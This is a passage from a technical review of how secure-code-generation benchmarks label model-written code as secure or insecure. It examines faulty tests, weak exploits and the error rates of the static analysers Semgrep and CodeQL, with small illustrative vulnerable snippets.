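5. Run the model's code against functional tests, which check that it works, and security tests, which check that the old flaw is gone.

For the invented SQL injection fix, the model would receive the program with `find_user` removed and be asked to write a function that looks up a user by name. The security test might pass `x' OR '1'='1` as the name and check that no rows come back.

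Benchmarks differ in where they start, how much code they remove and what they use as the security check.

| Benchmark | Starting version | Code removed | Security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Just before the fix | A whole feature around the changed lines | Tests from the fixing commit, some of which engineers rewrote |
| CASE-Bench | Just before the fix | The region an expert identifies as vulnerable (median 10 lines) | An exploit |
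| LSCBench | The vulnerable version | The smallest complete function around every changed range; whole files or more in larger versions of the task | Attacks that experts wrote for the benchmark |
| SecureVibeBench | Just before the commit that introduced the flaw | None; the model makes that commit's change itself | An exploit, plus Semgrep warnings |

Wu and colleagues remove whole functions in LSCBench because a gap that matched the diff exactly would reveal the shape of the fix. If a fix only adds lines, there is no old code to delete, so they remove the construct around the insertion. The median function-sized task has two gaps and 94 lines to write, although the median fix changes only 18 lines.

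SecureVibeBench took more work to build because Chen and colleagues had to find the commit that introduced each flaw. They listed candidate commits, then accepted one only if an exploit failed just before it, succeeded just after it, and failed again after the fix. Of the 4,993 vulnerabilities they started with, 254 passed this check and 105 remained after later checks.

They object that SusVibes starts too late, since developers usually introduced the flaw well before the version that preceded the fix. This is a fair objection to any claim that SusVibes recreates the situation in which developers made their mistake, but it doesn't make the labels false under the narrower claim that developers once wrote the feature with a known vulnerability.

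### How unrelated edits widen tasks and tests

LSCBench's rule would remove `count_users` as well as `find_user`, because the developer deleted an unused variable from `count_users`. The model would then have to write both functions, although only `find_user` matters to security, and a mistake in `count_users` could fail the whole task.

Wide tests cause more serious labeling errors. Suppose the same commit had also changed `count_users` to skip deactivated accounts and added a test for that. If the request was based on the old code, a model that followed it would count all users and fail the new test. If the builder treated every new test in a fixing commit as a security test, the benchmark would then record the model's code as insecure.

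Running the tests on the old and new versions doesn't catch this mistake. In SusVibes, a security test has to fail before the fix and pass after it, and the test for deactivated accounts does both. Zhao and colleagues therefore rely on other safeguards. Most of their tasks come from ReposVul, which already filters out code changes unrelated to the vulnerability. For tasks from MoreFixes, they keep only commits that score at least 65 for how closely they are linked to the CVE. This should exclude many wrong commits, but a closely linked commit can still be tangled.

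Their last safeguard is a coding agent that checks whether the request justifies each line of the fixed version. If it finds a line that goes beyond the request, the pipeline deletes a larger block of code, writes a new request and checks again. This should eliminate the commit with the deactivated accounts, since no request based on the old code would mention skipping them. But the security fix also goes beyond the request, which never mentions security, so the agent must accept the fix as a reasonable inference while still rejecting unrelated features.

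If an unrelated edit only reworks existing behaviour, deleting more code can bring that edit within the request, which keeps the edit but makes the task larger. SusVibes reference solutions average 175 lines, and the security fix accounts for about 30 of them. Much of that difference is deliberate, because Zhao and colleagues wanted feature-sized tasks.

LSCBench is better protected against wide functional tests, because its functional tests must pass on both the vulnerable and the fixed version, and every clause of the request must be true of both. A functional test for skipping deactivated accounts would fail on the vulnerable version, so the builders would have to drop it. However, Wu and colleagues selected its vulnerabilities by ranking public CVEs by difficulty, with fixes that touched more files and lines ranked higher. Croft and colleagues found that correct labels typically came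 from simple, focused commits, so this ranking probably favours tangled commits. An auditor of LSCBench should check whether each gap in a task is related to the flaw.

By contrast, Yu and colleagues excluded fixes that changed more than ten files when they built CASE-Bench. They later rejected 21 of the 236 remaining candidates because the vulnerable code did not form one coherent region.

The most direct treatment is to edit the reference patch. For *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built 213 tasks in which an agent repairs a flaw in a C or C++ program. They examined every developer patch by hand, removed changes unrelated to the vulnerability, and discarded tasks whose patch did not address the root cause. They found that unrelated changes were the more common problem, but do not say how many patches had them.

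SecureVibeBench builds each task from the commit that introduced the flaw, so unrelated edits in the later fix can't affect the task. The earlier commit may also be tangled, however. A language model writes the request from that commit's message, code and linked discussion, and may leave out a side change. The functional check then becomes a wide test, because it fails any answer that behaves differently from the original developers' code on any of the project's tests (434 on average).

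### How follow-on edits narrow tests

Developers often add something new as part of a fix, such as a helper function or the `InvalidName` error in the earlier example, and write tests that require it. Secure code without that addition fails those tests.

Five engineers looked for this problem in the security tests of 200 candidate tasks for SusVibes. They judged that 49.5% of the tests would accept any secure solution. The rest might reject some secure solutions, 44.0% even though they checked the right property and 6.5% because they were tied to the developers' own implementation. The engineers rewrote what they could, and 186 tasks remained after a second round of checks. Some narrow tests may remain, since Wu and colleagues found that a public SusVibes test for Django checks for a call to a defensive helper.

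Follow-on edits can also be in files that the model can't change. In 51 of CASE-Bench's 145 tasks, the original fix changed such files, and they stay in their vulnerable state, so a secure solution has to fit entirely inside the gap.

### Narrow and wide tests in ordinary coding benchmarks

The largest counts of narrow and wide tests come from SWE-bench and its successors. These benchmarks measure whether code works rather than whether it is secure, so they are not safety benchmarks, but their builders make tasks in much the same way. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request on GitHub) with the pull request (a proposed set of changes) that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the old code, and tests from the pull request check its answer. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after three engineers reviewed each one.

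OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further audit of 138 of those tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found material faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). Of the 138, 49 had narrow tests (35.5%), 26 had wide tests (18.8%) and seven had other faults (5.1%).

In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, a narrow test imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. A wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where a developer resolved three issues in one pull request. The task describes only one issue, but the tests cover all three.

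OpenAI does not say how many of the 26 wide tests came from bundled changes like this. As the nearest figure, *PAIChecker* (2026) reports that the pull request and issue do not match in 68 of the 500 tasks (13.6%). That total includes other mismatches, such as pull requests that repair an earlier pull request, so the number with bundled changes is presumably smaller.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It can't be generalized to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and a faulty test is one reason a model might keep failing. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. The audit did not cover the other 362.

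A check of all 500 tasks gives a figure somewhat above that minimum. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for tests that require more than the task states, and both models flagged 23% of the tasks. Loosening the flagged tests let 61% of 2,186 previously rejected answers pass. Some of those answers were probably wrong, since loosening the tests on unflagged tasks also let 29% of rejected answers pass.

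Another drawback of choosing tasks that models fail is that a security audit will find tests that reject good answers but overlook tests that accept bad ones, because models pass those. Likewise, an auditor who reviewed only "vulnerable" verdicts would never find a flaw that the grader had missed.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, which could be low because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter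 had passed.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. It counted each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or software environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
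| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but this does not mean that 66% had wrong results, because many repairs to the grading setup only limited which tests the grader ran, to prevent crashes and timeouts. The second row, the closest match to narrow and wide tests combined, covers 141 tasks (19%).

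### Requirements that a security task leaves out

Dan and colleagues usually fixed unstated requirements by adding them to the instructions. In one task, a program had to report the name of a macOS application. The hidden test expected `Sample`, but the original instructions led models to answer `Sample.app`, so they added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference patch, then had to pass the tests using only the new instructions.

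Repairing a security benchmark this way changes what it measures. If the request for `find_user` included an instruction to send the name separately as data, the task would no longer test whether the model can identify the risk on its own. The auditor has to loosen the test or discard the task instead.

The definition of a wide test also needs adjusting, because read literally it covers every security test in these benchmarks, whose requests deliberately leave out security. A more useful rule calls a security test wide if a competent developer who knew the program and was trying to write secure code could not have inferred the requirement. By this rule, CASE-Bench has eight candidates, the tasks in which Yu and colleagues' experts could not derive the security requirement even from the relevant code elsewhere in the program. Yu and colleagues found that excluding these tasks did not change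 the ranking of the methods they compared.

LSCBench may have more tasks with security requirements that models cannot infer from the request. The six models that Wu and colleagues tested produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks. They did so in only 2.4% of attempts at tasks on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses it should not contact, and 0.7% at tasks on information exposure. Wu and colleagues conclude that models fail to account for how people will use and attack their code. But the tasks in these last two categories depend on policies that the request does not state, such as which data a response may reveal, and some of those policies may be impossible to infer.

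Adding a sentence that asked for secure code raised the overall rate by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of four models, but these two types of flaw stayed near the bottom. This result is expected under either explanation. An auditor could test the explanations by giving the same tasks to security engineers who have not seen the fixes. A good starting point is the 57 of 150 scenarios in which no model's code passed at any task size, because the reference patch is the only solution reported to pass them.

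### Tests that accept vulnerable code

Most of LSCBench's scenarios come from *CVE-Factory* (2026), a system of language-model agents that turns CVE records into runnable tasks. Wu and colleagues' experts found that many of its security tests checked the program's source text instead of running an attack. Some searched the patched file for a keyword or an error message, and some never loaded the program. A model could pass some of these tests by adding a comment without fixing the vulnerability. Such tests can also fail secure code that uses different wording. Wu and colleagues don't report how many tests had this fault, but they considered it serious enough to rewrite the tests for all 226 CVEs they had selected.

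A test that runs a real attack can still be too weak if it runs only one. SEC-bench has 300 tasks in which an agent repairs a known flaw in a C or C++ program. A repair passes if the supplied exploit no longer works. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks.

Some of those repairs only stopped the crash. In mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, a compiler mistake caused the program to read invalid memory when it ran the compiled code. The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent added a check at the point of the crash. The check blocked the exploit, but other operations could still trigger the same mistake.

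For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause is away from where the program crashes. They generated variants of each exploit and checked that the repaired program still behaved correctly on harmless input. The table shows the share of tasks that the three best agents passed as checks were added.

| Agent | Original exploit | Plus exploit variants | Plus normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
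| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

These results can't be used to correct the SEC-bench score, because PatchBench's tasks were chosen to expose superficial repairs. The test behind the final column may also be a little too strict. It requires the repaired program's output to match the reference version's, so a valid repair that handles some input differently would fail.

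Exploit variants made less difference in CASE-Bench. Yu and colleagues wrote three variants for each of 40 tasks, and these broke 7.3% of the code that had resisted the first exploit, compared with 16% to 23% for the three agents in the table. One likely reason is that PatchBench gives agents the exploit and the crash report, so they can aim their repair at that attack, whereas models in CASE-Bench get neither. In a repair benchmark, resisting a single exploit is therefore weaker evidence that code is secure than in a benchmark where the model writes new code without knowing about the flaw.

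### Control runs

In a control run, the auditor puts code with a known answer through the grader. If the verdict is wrong, the auditor has found a fault without judging any model's work.

| Control | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code from before the fix | Passes functional tests, fails security tests | The security test misses the flaw |
| Reference patch | Passes both | The tests or software environment are broken |
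| A different secure implementation | Passes both | A narrow or wide test |
| A deny-all program, which refuses every request | Fails functional tests | The functional tests are too weak |
| Vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments | Passes functional tests, fails security tests | The security test reads the source text |

For `find_user`, the last control would look like this:

```
def find_user(db, name):
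    # query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    # return db.execute(query, (name,))
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The function behaves exactly as it did before the fix, so any security test it passes is checking the code's text instead of its behavior. Wu and colleagues ran this control on every LSCBench task and dropped the tasks that failed it. They also submitted an empty answer to 762 candidate tasks, and it failed both sets of tests in 754, as expected. In most of the other eight, the service could not start without the missing code, so every attack failed and the empty answer passed the security tests. Wu and colleagues withdrew the affected scenarios.

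The first two controls take the least work, since both versions of the code already exist, but they can't detect narrow or wide tests. SWE-bench selects tests that fail before the reference patch and pass after it, so its tasks pass both controls by design, yet OpenAI still found 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A different secure implementation is much more informative but takes more work, because someone has to write it without having seen the fix.

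Yu and colleagues did this for all of CASE-Bench, and the grader accepted 143 of the 145 alternatives, a rejection rate of 1.4% (95% confidence interval about 0.4% to 4.9%). It also gave the expected verdict on every vulnerable version, every reference patch and, with the strengthened functional tests, every deny-all program. The rejection rate is much lower than the share of developers' tests in SusVibes that could have rejected some secure solution, which was about half. But the two figures measure different things, because a test that rejects some secure solutions may accept the one that a reviewer happens to write. The reviewers sent 38 of the CASE-Bench tasks back for at least a second round of review, so the 143 probably describes the tasks after revision.

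The two rejected alternatives need further review. Yu and colleagues kept both tasks because the developers' own code passes when placed in the gap. This shows that each task has a solution, but doesn't explain why the grader rejected the alternative. If a reviewer confirms that the rejected code was secure, the tests are too narrow and need rewriting.

Control runs use code that people chose in advance, so an auditor should also check the grader's verdicts on code that models wrote. The verdicts of Yu and colleagues' grader matched the results of manual exploitation 95.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.90), which is strong evidence that the grader detects the one flaw each task was built around.

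## Benchmarks scored by static analysers

A benchmark that uses a static analyser as its grader needs no fixing commit and no tests, only the code that a model wrote. The code gets its verdict in five steps:

1. The analyser parses the code into a form that it can search.
2. It applies a set of rules, each of which describes a risky pattern.
3. Each match produces a warning with a rule name, a line number and usually a CWE number.
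4. The benchmark drops warnings that its builders consider irrelevant, such as those of low severity.
5. Code with any remaining warning counts as "insecure", and all other code counts as "secure".

The simplest rules match the wording of the code, such as SQL text joined to a variable with a plus sign. Other rules, including ones in CodeQL, trace a value from a source, where outside data enters the program, to a sink, where that data can do harm. In the invented program, the source is `request["name"]` in `show_profile` and the sink is `db.execute` in `find_user`. If a task asks the model only for `find_user`, the code has no source, and a rule that traces data may find nothing.

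The last step is the least reliable part of the procedure, because "secure" means only that no rule matched. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), which still uses CyberSecEval's rules, assigns its labels this way. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) lists four explanations for a result with no warnings: the analyser may not have scanned the file, may have failed to represent some construct in the code, may have no rule for the flaw, or may have a rule that found no path. In 33 cases where Semgrep reported nothing, the code was vulnerable in 14 and fixed in 19. Even for the 19 correct results, the lack of a warning does not show that Semgrep fully analysed the file.

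A static analyser flags a line for what it contains, whether or not a commit changed it. It would not flag the debug messages in the Zstandard commit, which led to three functions being labelled "vulnerable" in Big-Vul, unless they matched a rule. Labels from an analyser therefore avoid the errors caused by unrelated and follow-on edits, but they introduce others, because the analyser warns about patterns that are harmless in context and misses flaws that no rule covers. D2A, a vulnerability dataset that took its labels from an analyser's warnings, had the lowest accuracy (28.6%) of the datasets that Croft and colleagues checked.

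### CyberSecEval's check of its own rules

Bhatt and colleagues tested their grader when they published CyberSecEval in 2023. They labelled 50 model completions by hand in each of eight programming languages and compared the labels with the results of their 189 rules. Precision was 96% and recall was 79%, which they considered good enough to measure a model's overall tendency to write insecure code.

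Both figures depend on how Bhatt and colleagues built the benchmark. The rules flag insecure practices, so a warning about C's `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length, can count as correct even where the text always fits. They also used the rules to choose the tasks, searching open-source code for matches and asking models to continue or recreate the code around them. A model given such a task is likely to repeat a flaw that the rules cover, which should raise recall. The completions also came from 2023 models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so the check is now mainly of historical interest.

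Many analysers have been tested less than this. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analysers and found 182 papers that demonstrated a tool by counting its detections, but only 43 that reported precision and 39 that reported recall.

### A matching total with hundreds of wrong verdicts

Firouzi and Ghafari provide the most useful manual check of analysers on model-written code. GPT-4o wrote ten answers to each of 108 Python tasks, 1,080 in total. The reviewers found 61% of the answers secure, and their kappa of 0.94 comes from the 108 answers that both of them judged. Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%, so Semgrep looks almost perfect if you compare only the totals.

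Precision and recall show roughly how many mistakes of each kind an analyser made. About 421 of the 1,080 answers (39%) were vulnerable. Semgrep had a recall of 0.54, so it caught about 227 of them and missed about 194. Its precision was 0.52, so those 227 were 52% of the roughly 437 answers it flagged, and the other 210 or so were flagged wrongly. The same calculation works for CodeQL, which had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67.

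| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and flagged | 227 | 143 |
| Secure but flagged (false alarm) | 210 | 71 |
| Vulnerable but not flagged (miss) | 194 | 278 |
| Secure and not flagged | 449 | 588 |
| Total classified as secure | 643 (60%) | 866 (80%) |
| Verdicts that match the reviewers | 676 (63%) | 731 (68%) |

Semgrep's total is within 16 answers of the reviewers' 659, but only because its 210 false alarms nearly cancel its 194 misses. In all, 404 of its verdicts are wrong. CodeQL made fewer mistakes, but its total is much further off.

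The rebuilt agreement rates contradict the text of the paper, which gives 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even at the limits of their rounding, the published precision, recall and share of vulnerable answers give 62% to 64% for Semgrep and 67% to 68% for CodeQL. The table of precision and recall is probably more reliable than the text, since it reproduces the published 60% and 80%. The discrepancy matters for choosing a grader, because CodeQL is the more accurate tool according to the table, not Semgrep as the text has it.

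Neither Semgrep nor CodeQL did well on either set of figures. A grader that called every answer secure would have agreed with the reviewers 61% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.22 for Semgrep and 0.25 for CodeQL when calculated from the rebuilt counts.

Using both tools still leaves many errors. When Firouzi and Ghafari counted only flaws on which the tools agreed, precision rose to 0.76 but recall fell to 0.30. The overlap implies that accepting a warning from either tool would catch about 58% of the vulnerable answers, but about half of the flagged answers would be secure. Both tools missed a flaw in code that redirects visitors to another page. The model had written a check meant to allow only one domain, but an attacker might get past it by putting the permitted domain before an @ sign and a hostile one after it, because browsers treat the part before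 the sign as a user name.

These error rates may not hold for other code. Ten answers to one task often share a flaw, so the study's statistical precision is closer to that of a sample of 108 independent answers than one of 1,080. The reviewers judged only the target CWE, but both tools often warned about others. If those warnings counted towards a verdict, some of the 210 false alarms may have been correct warnings about a different weakness.

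### How much depends on the rules

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) ran three analysers on the code that a version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for 1,140 tasks. CodeQL rated 99% of it secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. Bearer reported the use of risky cryptography 200 times. If each report concerned a different program, this weakness could have lowered Bearer's score by up to 18 percentage points.

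Dai and colleagues also checked a small sample of another model's code by hand. CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Bandit missed 18 and Bearer 12. (The paper gives the sample size as 44, but the counts for each tool add up to 42.)

CodeQL performed far better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them written for the benchmark's own scenarios. Earlier researchers had inspected the rules by hand and reported two mistakes, which CodeQL's developers fixed. Sun and colleagues then reviewed 40 verdicts and found 37 correct. This is about the best one can expect from an analyser, and it required rules fitted to the tasks.

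The 90.5% recall needs adjusting before it can be applied to the whole benchmark, because the review deliberately covered about as many flagged programs as unflagged ones, and unflagged programs are more common. Suppose CodeQL flags 25% of all programs, roughly the rate for several of the models tested. If 95% of those warnings are correct, as in the sample, CodeQL catches flaws in 23.8% of all programs. If 10% of the unflagged programs are vulnerable, it misses flaws in another 7.5% of all programs. Recall is then 23.8 / 31.3, or 76%. The 10% is very uncertain, because it comes from two misses among 20 programs (95% confidence interval about 3% to 30%).

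### The same analysers on three benchmarks

Lunghi and colleagues compared warnings from Semgrep and Bandit with verdicts from other graders. They included only programs that worked, and counted a program as flagged if either tool raised a warning. The table gives reconstructed counts for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, over three runs of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Source of the other verdict | Insecure, flagged | Secure, flagged | Insecure, not flagged | Secure, not flagged | Recall |
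|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 9 | 3 | 206 | 129 | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | Exploits | 22 | 35 | 46 | 63 | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | LLM judge | 90 | 99 | 6 | 16 | 93.8% |

Recall ranges from 4.2% to 93.8%, although the model and the analysers are the same in every row. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks, the analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure working programs across the three models that Lunghi and colleagues tested. Many of the flaws in those programs have no visible pattern for a rule to match. Recall is highest on RiskyPy because analysers helped to select its tasks. A similar selection probably raised recall on CyberSecEval, where it is 79%.

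The analysers had high recall on RiskyPy but raised many false alarms. They flagged 90% of DeepSeek's working programs, including most of those the judge considered secure. On BaxBench, exploits succeeded against 38.6% of DeepSeek's flagged programs and 41.0% of all its working programs, so the warnings did not help identify exploitable code.

Many of the false alarms on BaxBench come from one Semgrep rule, which warns when a web server listens on the address 0.0.0.0. Such a server accepts connections on all the machine's network interfaces, which can expose it to outsiders. But BaxBench runs each server in an isolated container and requires this setting so that its tests can connect. The warning is therefore a false alarm for this task, even though the rule matches the code correctly.

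Acting on the warning can also break the program. Lunghi and colleagues showed models the analyser's warnings while they wrote the code, and told them to put the task first if the two conflicted. In 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had matched and the program written without warnings worked, the model still removed the required setting. Neither the tests nor the exploits could then reach the server. An auditor might mistake the broken code for safer code because it produced fewer warnings and fewer successful attacks.

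### Broken and empty code

An analyser finds little to flag in code that does nothing, such as an empty `find_user`. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can inflate a score. The study tested three techniques for making models write safer code, and checked the results with CodeQL and with tests of both function and security. All percentages below are shares of the expected answers, including those a model failed to produce.

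| Technique | CodeQL: secure | Tests: did not run correctly | Tests: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

Their abstract says that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs did not work, but those figures are shares of all expected outputs. The table lets us calculate a minimum share for the "secure" ones. CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's outputs, so even if every flagged output was broken, at least 58.5% of all outputs were both broken and "secure". That is 59% of PromSec's "secure" outputs. The minimums are 50% for SVEN and 44% for SafeCoder, so the problem is about as bad as the abstract suggests, or worse. A second table, which combines all the graders, is less trustworthy because it reports more secure, working code than the tests alone do, and a stricter standard can't accept more programs.

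Tessa and colleagues also say that CodeQL overestimates security by 7 to 21 times. This is an unfair criticism of CodeQL, which looks only for flaws, because the tests it is compared with also require the program to work. But it is a reasonable criticism of a benchmark that reports CodeQL's result as "secure code".

To see how techniques of this kind break programs, Dai and colleagues applied four of them separately to 146 programs by DeepSeek-Coder that worked but contained flaws. In 183 cases, the resulting program no longer worked and no longer triggered a warning. They read those cases by hand and found that 143 (78%) had lost the code connected with the flaw. The rest included nonsense text and code for another task. In eight cases, the flaw was still there and the analysers had missed it.

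Both teams tested models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may do better on simple programs, since 96.3% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's unaided programs for RiskyPy worked. But only 65.9% worked on BaxBench, so the problem remains for harder tasks.

Benchmark builders have tried partial remedies. Sun and colleagues leave out code that does not compile, but an empty function can be valid Python and pass this filter. Bhatt and colleagues reported a separate quality score based on how closely the model's text resembled the original code, but that score can be low for a correct program written differently and high for a program broken by a single character. The better remedy is to run functional tests on the same answers and report the share that both work and pass the analyser.

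### Costs, repeatability and trends

Analysers have several advantages as graders. They don't run the code, so nobody has to build a software environment or write an exploit for each task. A fixed version of the rules gives the same verdict on the same code every time, and anyone can look up which rule produced it. CyberSecEval's rules also work on fragments that do not compile. Static analysis let Sun and colleagues grade 25 answers per prompt, at three settings and with ten random seeds, for many versions of several models, which human reviewers could not have done.

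An inaccurate grader can also be good enough for comparing models, provided that its errors are stable. The share of programs that an analyser flags is

flagged = r × v + f × (1 − v)

where v is the share of programs that are insecure, r is recall, and f is the share of secure programs that it flags by mistake. If r and f are the same for two models, their flagged shares differ by (r − f) times the true difference. As long as r is larger than f, the models come out in the right order. The gap shrinks, though. With Semgrep's figures from Firouzi and Ghafari (r = 0.54, f = 0.32), a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as about 2.

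Results from Lunghi and colleagues suggest that r and f differ between models. On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged 90% of DeepSeek's working programs and 77% of those by Qwen2.5-72B, which makes DeepSeek look less safe. But the LLM judge considered more of Qwen's programs insecure (58.0%, compared with 45.5% of DeepSeek's). Among programs that the judge considered secure, the analysers flagged 86% of DeepSeek's but only 71% of Qwen's. The judge makes mistakes too, but on BaxBench the analysers also missed a difference that exploits revealed. They flagged similar shares of the two models' programs (34% and 37%), while the exploits succeeded against 41% of DeepSeek's working programs and 61% of Qwen's.

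An analyser's error rates can change even for a single model if someone uses the analyser to improve that model's code. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues tested four techniques that used an analyser's warnings to guide each of three models. The share of programs that worked and drew no warning rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and that the judge considered secure rose significantly in only two. A trend in warnings is therefore most believable when it covers the same tasks and similar code, and when nobody has trained or guided the model with that analyser. Checking a small sample by hand at the start and end of the trend would show whether the error rates had changed.

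### A starting codebook

In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) have already done much of the work of a label audit for false alarms. They reviewed 500 false CodeQL warnings in Java projects, wrote down why each was false, and grouped the reasons. In 183 cases, CodeQL had missed a check or other constraint that made the code safe. In 147, the code ran in a harmless context, such as a test, and in 138, CodeQL had treated trusted data as if an attacker controlled it. The other 32 involved parallel operations or a wrongly identified sink. These proportions do not represent a typical CodeQL run, because the sample took 50 warnings from each of ten rules, although one of those rules produced 60% of the warnings before sampling.

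Fewer studies examine why analysers miss flaws. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) examined 74 vulnerabilities that its own rules had missed. Incomplete patterns caused 28 of the misses, and 15 occurred because the tool could not determine which function the program would call at runtime.

The codebook below combines these categories with the errors described earlier in this section.

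| Wrong verdict | Code | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Insecure" | Safeguard overlooked | The program already prevents the harm | It checks a file path against an allowed folder before opening the file |
| "Insecure" | Harmless context | The flagged code cannot do damage where it runs | A risky call in a test file |
| "Insecure" | Trusted data | An attacker cannot control the value | A query built from a fixed list of names |
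| "Insecure" | Required by the task | The instructions demand the flagged behaviour | Listening on 0.0.0.0 in BaxBench |
| "Insecure" | Outside the claim | The warning is right but concerns another weakness | Weak cryptography in a task about SQL injection |
| "Secure" | No rule | No rule describes this kind of flaw | A missing check of who owns a payment |
| "Secure" | Rule too narrow | A rule exists but does not cover this form | A query built with a formatting function instead of a plus sign |
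| "Secure" | Lost data flow | The analyser cannot follow the data to the flaw | `find_user` without `show_profile` |
| "Secure" | Weak safeguard | An attacker can get past the program's check | The redirect check and the @ sign |
| "Secure" | Not analysed | The tool skipped the code, could not parse it or ran out of time | A rule that times out on the file |
| "Secure" | Does not work | The program avoids the flaw by failing at its task | The empty `find_user` |

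The last code applies only if the benchmark uses "secure" to describe usable code. Otherwise, labelling an empty function "secure" is correct under the stated definition, and the auditor should object to the definition.

A reviewer can usually explain a false alarm by reading the program, but finding the cause of a miss takes some experimenting. The reviewer can first check the log to see whether the analyser skipped a file or stopped early. If it did neither, the reviewer can run the rules on a textbook example of the same flaw. If the example triggers no warning, that suggests the rule set has no suitable rule. If it does trigger one, the reviewer can simplify the model's code one piece at a time until a warning appears, and the last piece removed points to the cause.

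Some misses will remain unexplained, so the codebook also needs an "unresolved" option. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* describes a flaw in the music program MilkyTracker that Semgrep missed while two of its rules timed out. The timeouts happened in a different file from the one the developers repaired, so they may not be the cause of the miss.

At the error rates that Firouzi and Ghafari found, reviewers would need to check about 260 Semgrep verdicts or 300 CodeQL verdicts to collect 97 errors, enough to estimate each code's share of the errors with a 10-point margin. They could save time by starting with the rules that match most often. In the main guidance experiment by Lunghi and colleagues, only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted a model.

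Correcting a rule is more effective when the tasks stay the same. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote their ten CodeQL rules to recognise the 500 false alarms they had studied. The new rules removed 82% of those, but only 16% of the findings in the full collection, because many safeguards were specific to one project. The new rules also missed one of eight known true findings. In a benchmark, every model faces the same tasks, so if the builders switch off the 0.0.0.0 rule for BaxBench, they remove that false alarm for every model they test.

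## Benchmarks scored by security tests and by language models

BaxBench runs each model-written web server in a container and sends it requests, rather than using a static analyser. It first runs functional tests to check that the server meets its specification, then runs exploits against it. A program counts as correct and secure if it passes every functional test and no exploit succeeds. BaxBench has 28 scenarios, such as a calculator or a login service, and models must implement each one in 14 web frameworks. Security experts wrote the exploits for each scenario.

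### What a passed security test establishes

In the calculator scenario, the model must write a server that takes an arithmetic expression, such as `1 + 2*3`, and returns the result. The easiest solution in Python is to pass the text to `eval`, which runs any Python expression it receives. The security test sends the server 12 pieces of code, written in four programming languages and meant to reveal the name of the server's user account or create a file called `danger.txt`. If the name comes back or the file appears, the program is insecure. Otherwise the test reports "test ok".

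That result means only that these 12 attacks had no visible effect. All three Python attacks contain the word `__import__`, so the invented function below would survive them:

```
def calculate(expression):
    if "__import__" in expression:
        raise ValueError("Invalid input")
    return str(eval(expression))
```

An attacker could still send `open('/etc/passwd').read()` and get back a list of the server's user accounts. The label "secure" would be false even though the test worked as its builders intended.

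A successful exploit is much stronger evidence, because a server that returns its account name has run the attacker's code. *BaxBench* therefore describes its exploits as a "sound upper bound for security", meaning that the true share of secure programs can't be higher than the share that survives the exploits. This holds only if every successful exploit does real harm. Functional tests that wrongly reject good programs also push the combined score for correct and secure programs below its true value.

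### A second set of tests for the same programs

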